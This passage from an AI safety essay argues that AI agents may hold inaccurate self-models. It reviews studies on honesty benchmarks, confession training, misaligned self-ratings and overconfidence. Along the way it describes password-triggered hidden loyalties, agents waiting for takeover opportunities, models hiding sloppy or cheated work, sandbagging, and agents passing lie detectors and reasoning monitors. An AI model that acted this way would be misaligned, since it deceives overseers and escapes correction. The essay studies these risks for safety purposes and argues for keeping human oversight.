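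A failure caused by overconfidence is also easy to misread. titotal mentions that a laughably bad attack could persuade people that AI isn't a threat, and Carlsmith worries that people will blame earlier bad behavior on a lack of intelligence instead of on bad goals. Developers could also make the agent more dangerous by repairing it. It has two faults, a goal its designers didn't intend and an inflated forecast. Forecasts are easier to check than goals, so developers may correct the forecast and leave the goal alone. The repaired agent would then be the patient one, which waits for a 90 percent chance.

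### Honest reports from an agent that is wrong about itself

Many safety tests ask an AI system about itself. A test for honesty may catch a system that lies, but an honest system that is wrong about its motives will pass. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, from accuracy, meaning whether its beliefs are true. The benchmark first gives a model a reason to state something false, such as a request to draft a misleading press statement. It then tests what the model believes by asking about the same fact several times in neutral terms.

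Of the 30 models tested, none was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Honesty and accuracy can therefore change in opposite directions, so a measure of one is a poor guide to the other.

Ren and colleagues asked models about facts such as the poverty rate in the United States. If a tester used the same method to ask whether a model would resist being shut down, a model that sincerely believed it would cooperate would say so both under pressure and in neutral conditions. It would get full marks for honesty even if it would actually resist.

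Training for honesty leaves this kind of error in place. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not lower the reward for the answer. On tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. Almost all of these happened because the model was confused, for example when it hadn't noticed its mistake.

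That is a good result for honesty, and it shows what inaccuracy remains when a model has little reason to lie. It also concerns the easiest kind of self-report, since the model only has to compare an answer it has just given with a list of instructions. When a model predicts how it would act in a situation it has never been in, it has no answer to compare.

### Agents that don't know their goals are bad

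*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI system unknowingly misaligned if human overseers are more confident than the system that it will behave terribly in some situations. One example is a system whose developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data. It might act well for years because taking over never occurs to it, then try to take over when it meets an obvious opportunity. Another might have a secret loyalty that a password activates, and not know about it until it sees the password.

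A system that wrongly expects to behave well would say that it expects to, and a lie detector would not flag the statement. Monitors that check its reasoning for bad intentions would find none, because it wouldn't have formed any yet.

The post roughly estimates that this would happen in 4.5 percent of misaligned systems. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that a misaligned system can't learn its values by looking inward, a 30 percent chance that it can't work them out from its past behavior, and a 60 percent chance that human researchers can discover them while the system can't. The guesses may not be independent, since a system that is bad at looking inward may also be bad at reflecting on its record, which would make the true figure higher. The definition also leaves out systems whose goals neither they nor their developers understand, which are at least as bad for someone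 relying on self-reports.

The evidence on whether models can recognize their own bad tendencies is mixed. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a narrow bad task, such as answering trivia questions wrongly or writing insecure code, and it became harmful in many other ways too. It also rated itself as more harmful and dishonest than the original model did. Further training reversed both changes, and measures of harmful output, stated intent and self-assessment moved together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.90.

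Blandfort and Pawar, by contrast, found correlations of at most 0.24 between models' predictions of their own behavior and what they did. Both results can be right. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, training produced a large, general change in the model's behavior, and the model's self-rating moved in the same direction. Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions about particular behaviors, such as giving in to pushback. Similarly, a man may know that poor sleep has made him bad-tempered without being able to predict which meeting will make him shout. A safety test needs both general and specific self-knowledge, and models seem to be weaker at the specific kind.

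### Would honest but mistaken agents be easy to manage?

A participant on an AI safety forum asked what risks would remain if researchers managed to make AI systems honest. The participant pointed out that chief executives of tobacco companies believe their work is justified, and so do soldiers on both sides of a war. People who didn't believe in the cause would be less likely to reach such positions, so selection can put people with harmful false beliefs in power even when everyone is honest. Honest AI systems might deceive themselves in the same way.

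Another participant agreed but thought this problem would be much easier to solve than making AI systems honest. If an honest system were convinced that a bad goal was justified, people would probably find out and could give it less power or stop using it.

This reply works for a system that knows its goal but has a mistaken reason for it. A tobacco executive says openly that he sells cigarettes, and anyone who objects can act on that. The reply doesn't work for a system that is mistaken about its goal. The manager who promotes his friends will sincerely tell the board that he promotes on merit, and the board will learn otherwise only by comparing his promotions with the candidates' records.

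Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also recommend, in effect, comparing a model's words with its actions when they criticize safety tests that work like questionnaires. A typical test describes a situation in a few lines and asks a language model what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we can learn little from these answers about an AI agent built on the same model. An agent works through long streams of emails, files and messages in which nobody points out the moral question, and it can use tools and act over many steps. They also argue that the tests make "strong assumptions" about how accurately models can report on their own behavior.

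Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when working as agents. They also note that models can answer differently when the wording of a question changes slightly. If two answers to the same question disagree, at least one is a false prediction. The two concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it is still unclear how far the answers carry over. But the burden of proof should fall on anyone who uses a questionnaire to show that a model is safe, because they are relying on a self-model they haven't checked.

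Inaccurate self-models strengthen one part of Carlsmith's argument. He worries that people will use dangerous systems because the systems look attractive, and he expects some of these systems to deceive people deliberately. A dangerous system that sincerely describes itself as harmless looks just as attractive, without needing the skill to deceive anyone. An agent could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, but it would need an accurate view of them to do so.

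Developers who discover such an agent have to decide whether to tell it. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* gives reasons for and against. An agent that learns of its bad goal might pursue it more consistently, and it might stop doing useful work if it no longer expects to gain anything by seeming well behaved. But developers might find it easier to reach an agreement with an agent that knows what it wants.

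### Accidents without a bid for power

An agent that overrates itself can cause harm without having bad goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that tries to make money for its owner on the stock market but loses money because it was wrong about a share price. The designers didn't intend the loss, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as misaligned behavior, because the system was trying to do what they wanted. His argument doesn't cover accidents of this kind.

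An inaccurate self-model can be expensive even when the agent isn't trying to gain anything for itself. Suppose an agent updates customer databases. A human check costs $20 and catches any mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs $1,000, so a check is worth buying whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 percent. The agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of its jobs but estimates 1 percent, so it never asks for a check. Its mistakes cost its owner an average of $100 a job, compared with $20 for checking every job. Over 1,000 jobs, the difference is $80,000.

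The coding models that Barkan and his colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when they accepted contracts they then failed. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that their results support keeping human oversight, especially of high-stakes decisions, over simply relying on what agents report about themselves. They add that telling agents to look for bugs reduces overconfidence but doesn't justify removing that oversight.

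False records make such accidents harder to trace. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems often seem to try to make sloppy or incomplete work look good. On very hard, long-running tasks, they quite commonly cheat without making it clear. Later AI systems working on the same project often don't report the cheating either. Redwood Research thinks this is probably both because those systems are misaligned themselves and because the earlier write-up has convinced them. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could be misled in the same way about its own past work, and could then honestly report a false record of what it has achieved.

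Carlsmith argues that harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, because it is limited by the power they already have and they won't resist correction. That difference is real, but people may decide how much power to give an agent partly based on how well it says it performs. If an agent is put in charge of a hospital's drug orders because it sincerely overstated its reliability, it already has enough power to do serious harm.

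### Whether the errors shrink as the stakes rise

One reply is that errors in self-models will fade as agents take on longer and more important work, because longer tasks make overconfidence easier to see. Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each one but believes it has a 99 percent chance. On a single stage, its forecast is only 9 percentage points too high, which takes many attempts to detect. On the whole project, it expects to succeed about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰) but succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a customer who pays for three projects will probably notice.

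Serious failures also give developers a reason to fix the problem, and methods for training accurate confidence exist. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion, since an agent that can reach long-term goals must act on fairly accurate information about what its actions do. On this view, any agent that becomes able to threaten humanity will have learned its limits long before then.

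The reply is strongest for ordinary work that someone checks, and much weaker for anything an agent can't practice. Bayesian Investor expects AI systems to be well calibrated about predictions that are easy to test, but sees no reason to expect the same of an early system's predictions about new kinds of conflict with humans. Fighting a war, for example, depends on theories of cause and effect that are hard to test beforehand. It is also hard for an agent to learn from a failed attempt to seize power, because it may not get a second chance.

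Longer tasks don't guarantee checking either. Redwood Research found misleading work mostly on larger, harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. In the software repair experiment by Barkan and his colleagues, some models became more overconfident as they worked. In the bidding experiment, the client never saw finished work, so the agents had nothing to gain from judging more accurately what they could deliver.

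An agent might still learn a general correction from the tasks it can practice. If its first forecasts of its own success on a hundred new kinds of work were all about 20 points too high, it could subtract 20 points on the next unfamiliar task, including a chance to seize power. This correction would make the agent safer to trust with a database but, if its goals were bad, harder to catch.

An agent learns about its ability from failed projects, but those failures do little to correct its beliefs about its motives. Long, costly tasks may therefore produce agents that judge their chances of success well but misdescribe why they act. If such an agent had bad goals, it could wait until it noticed a good opportunity to act on them, and before then it could pass an honesty test without lying.
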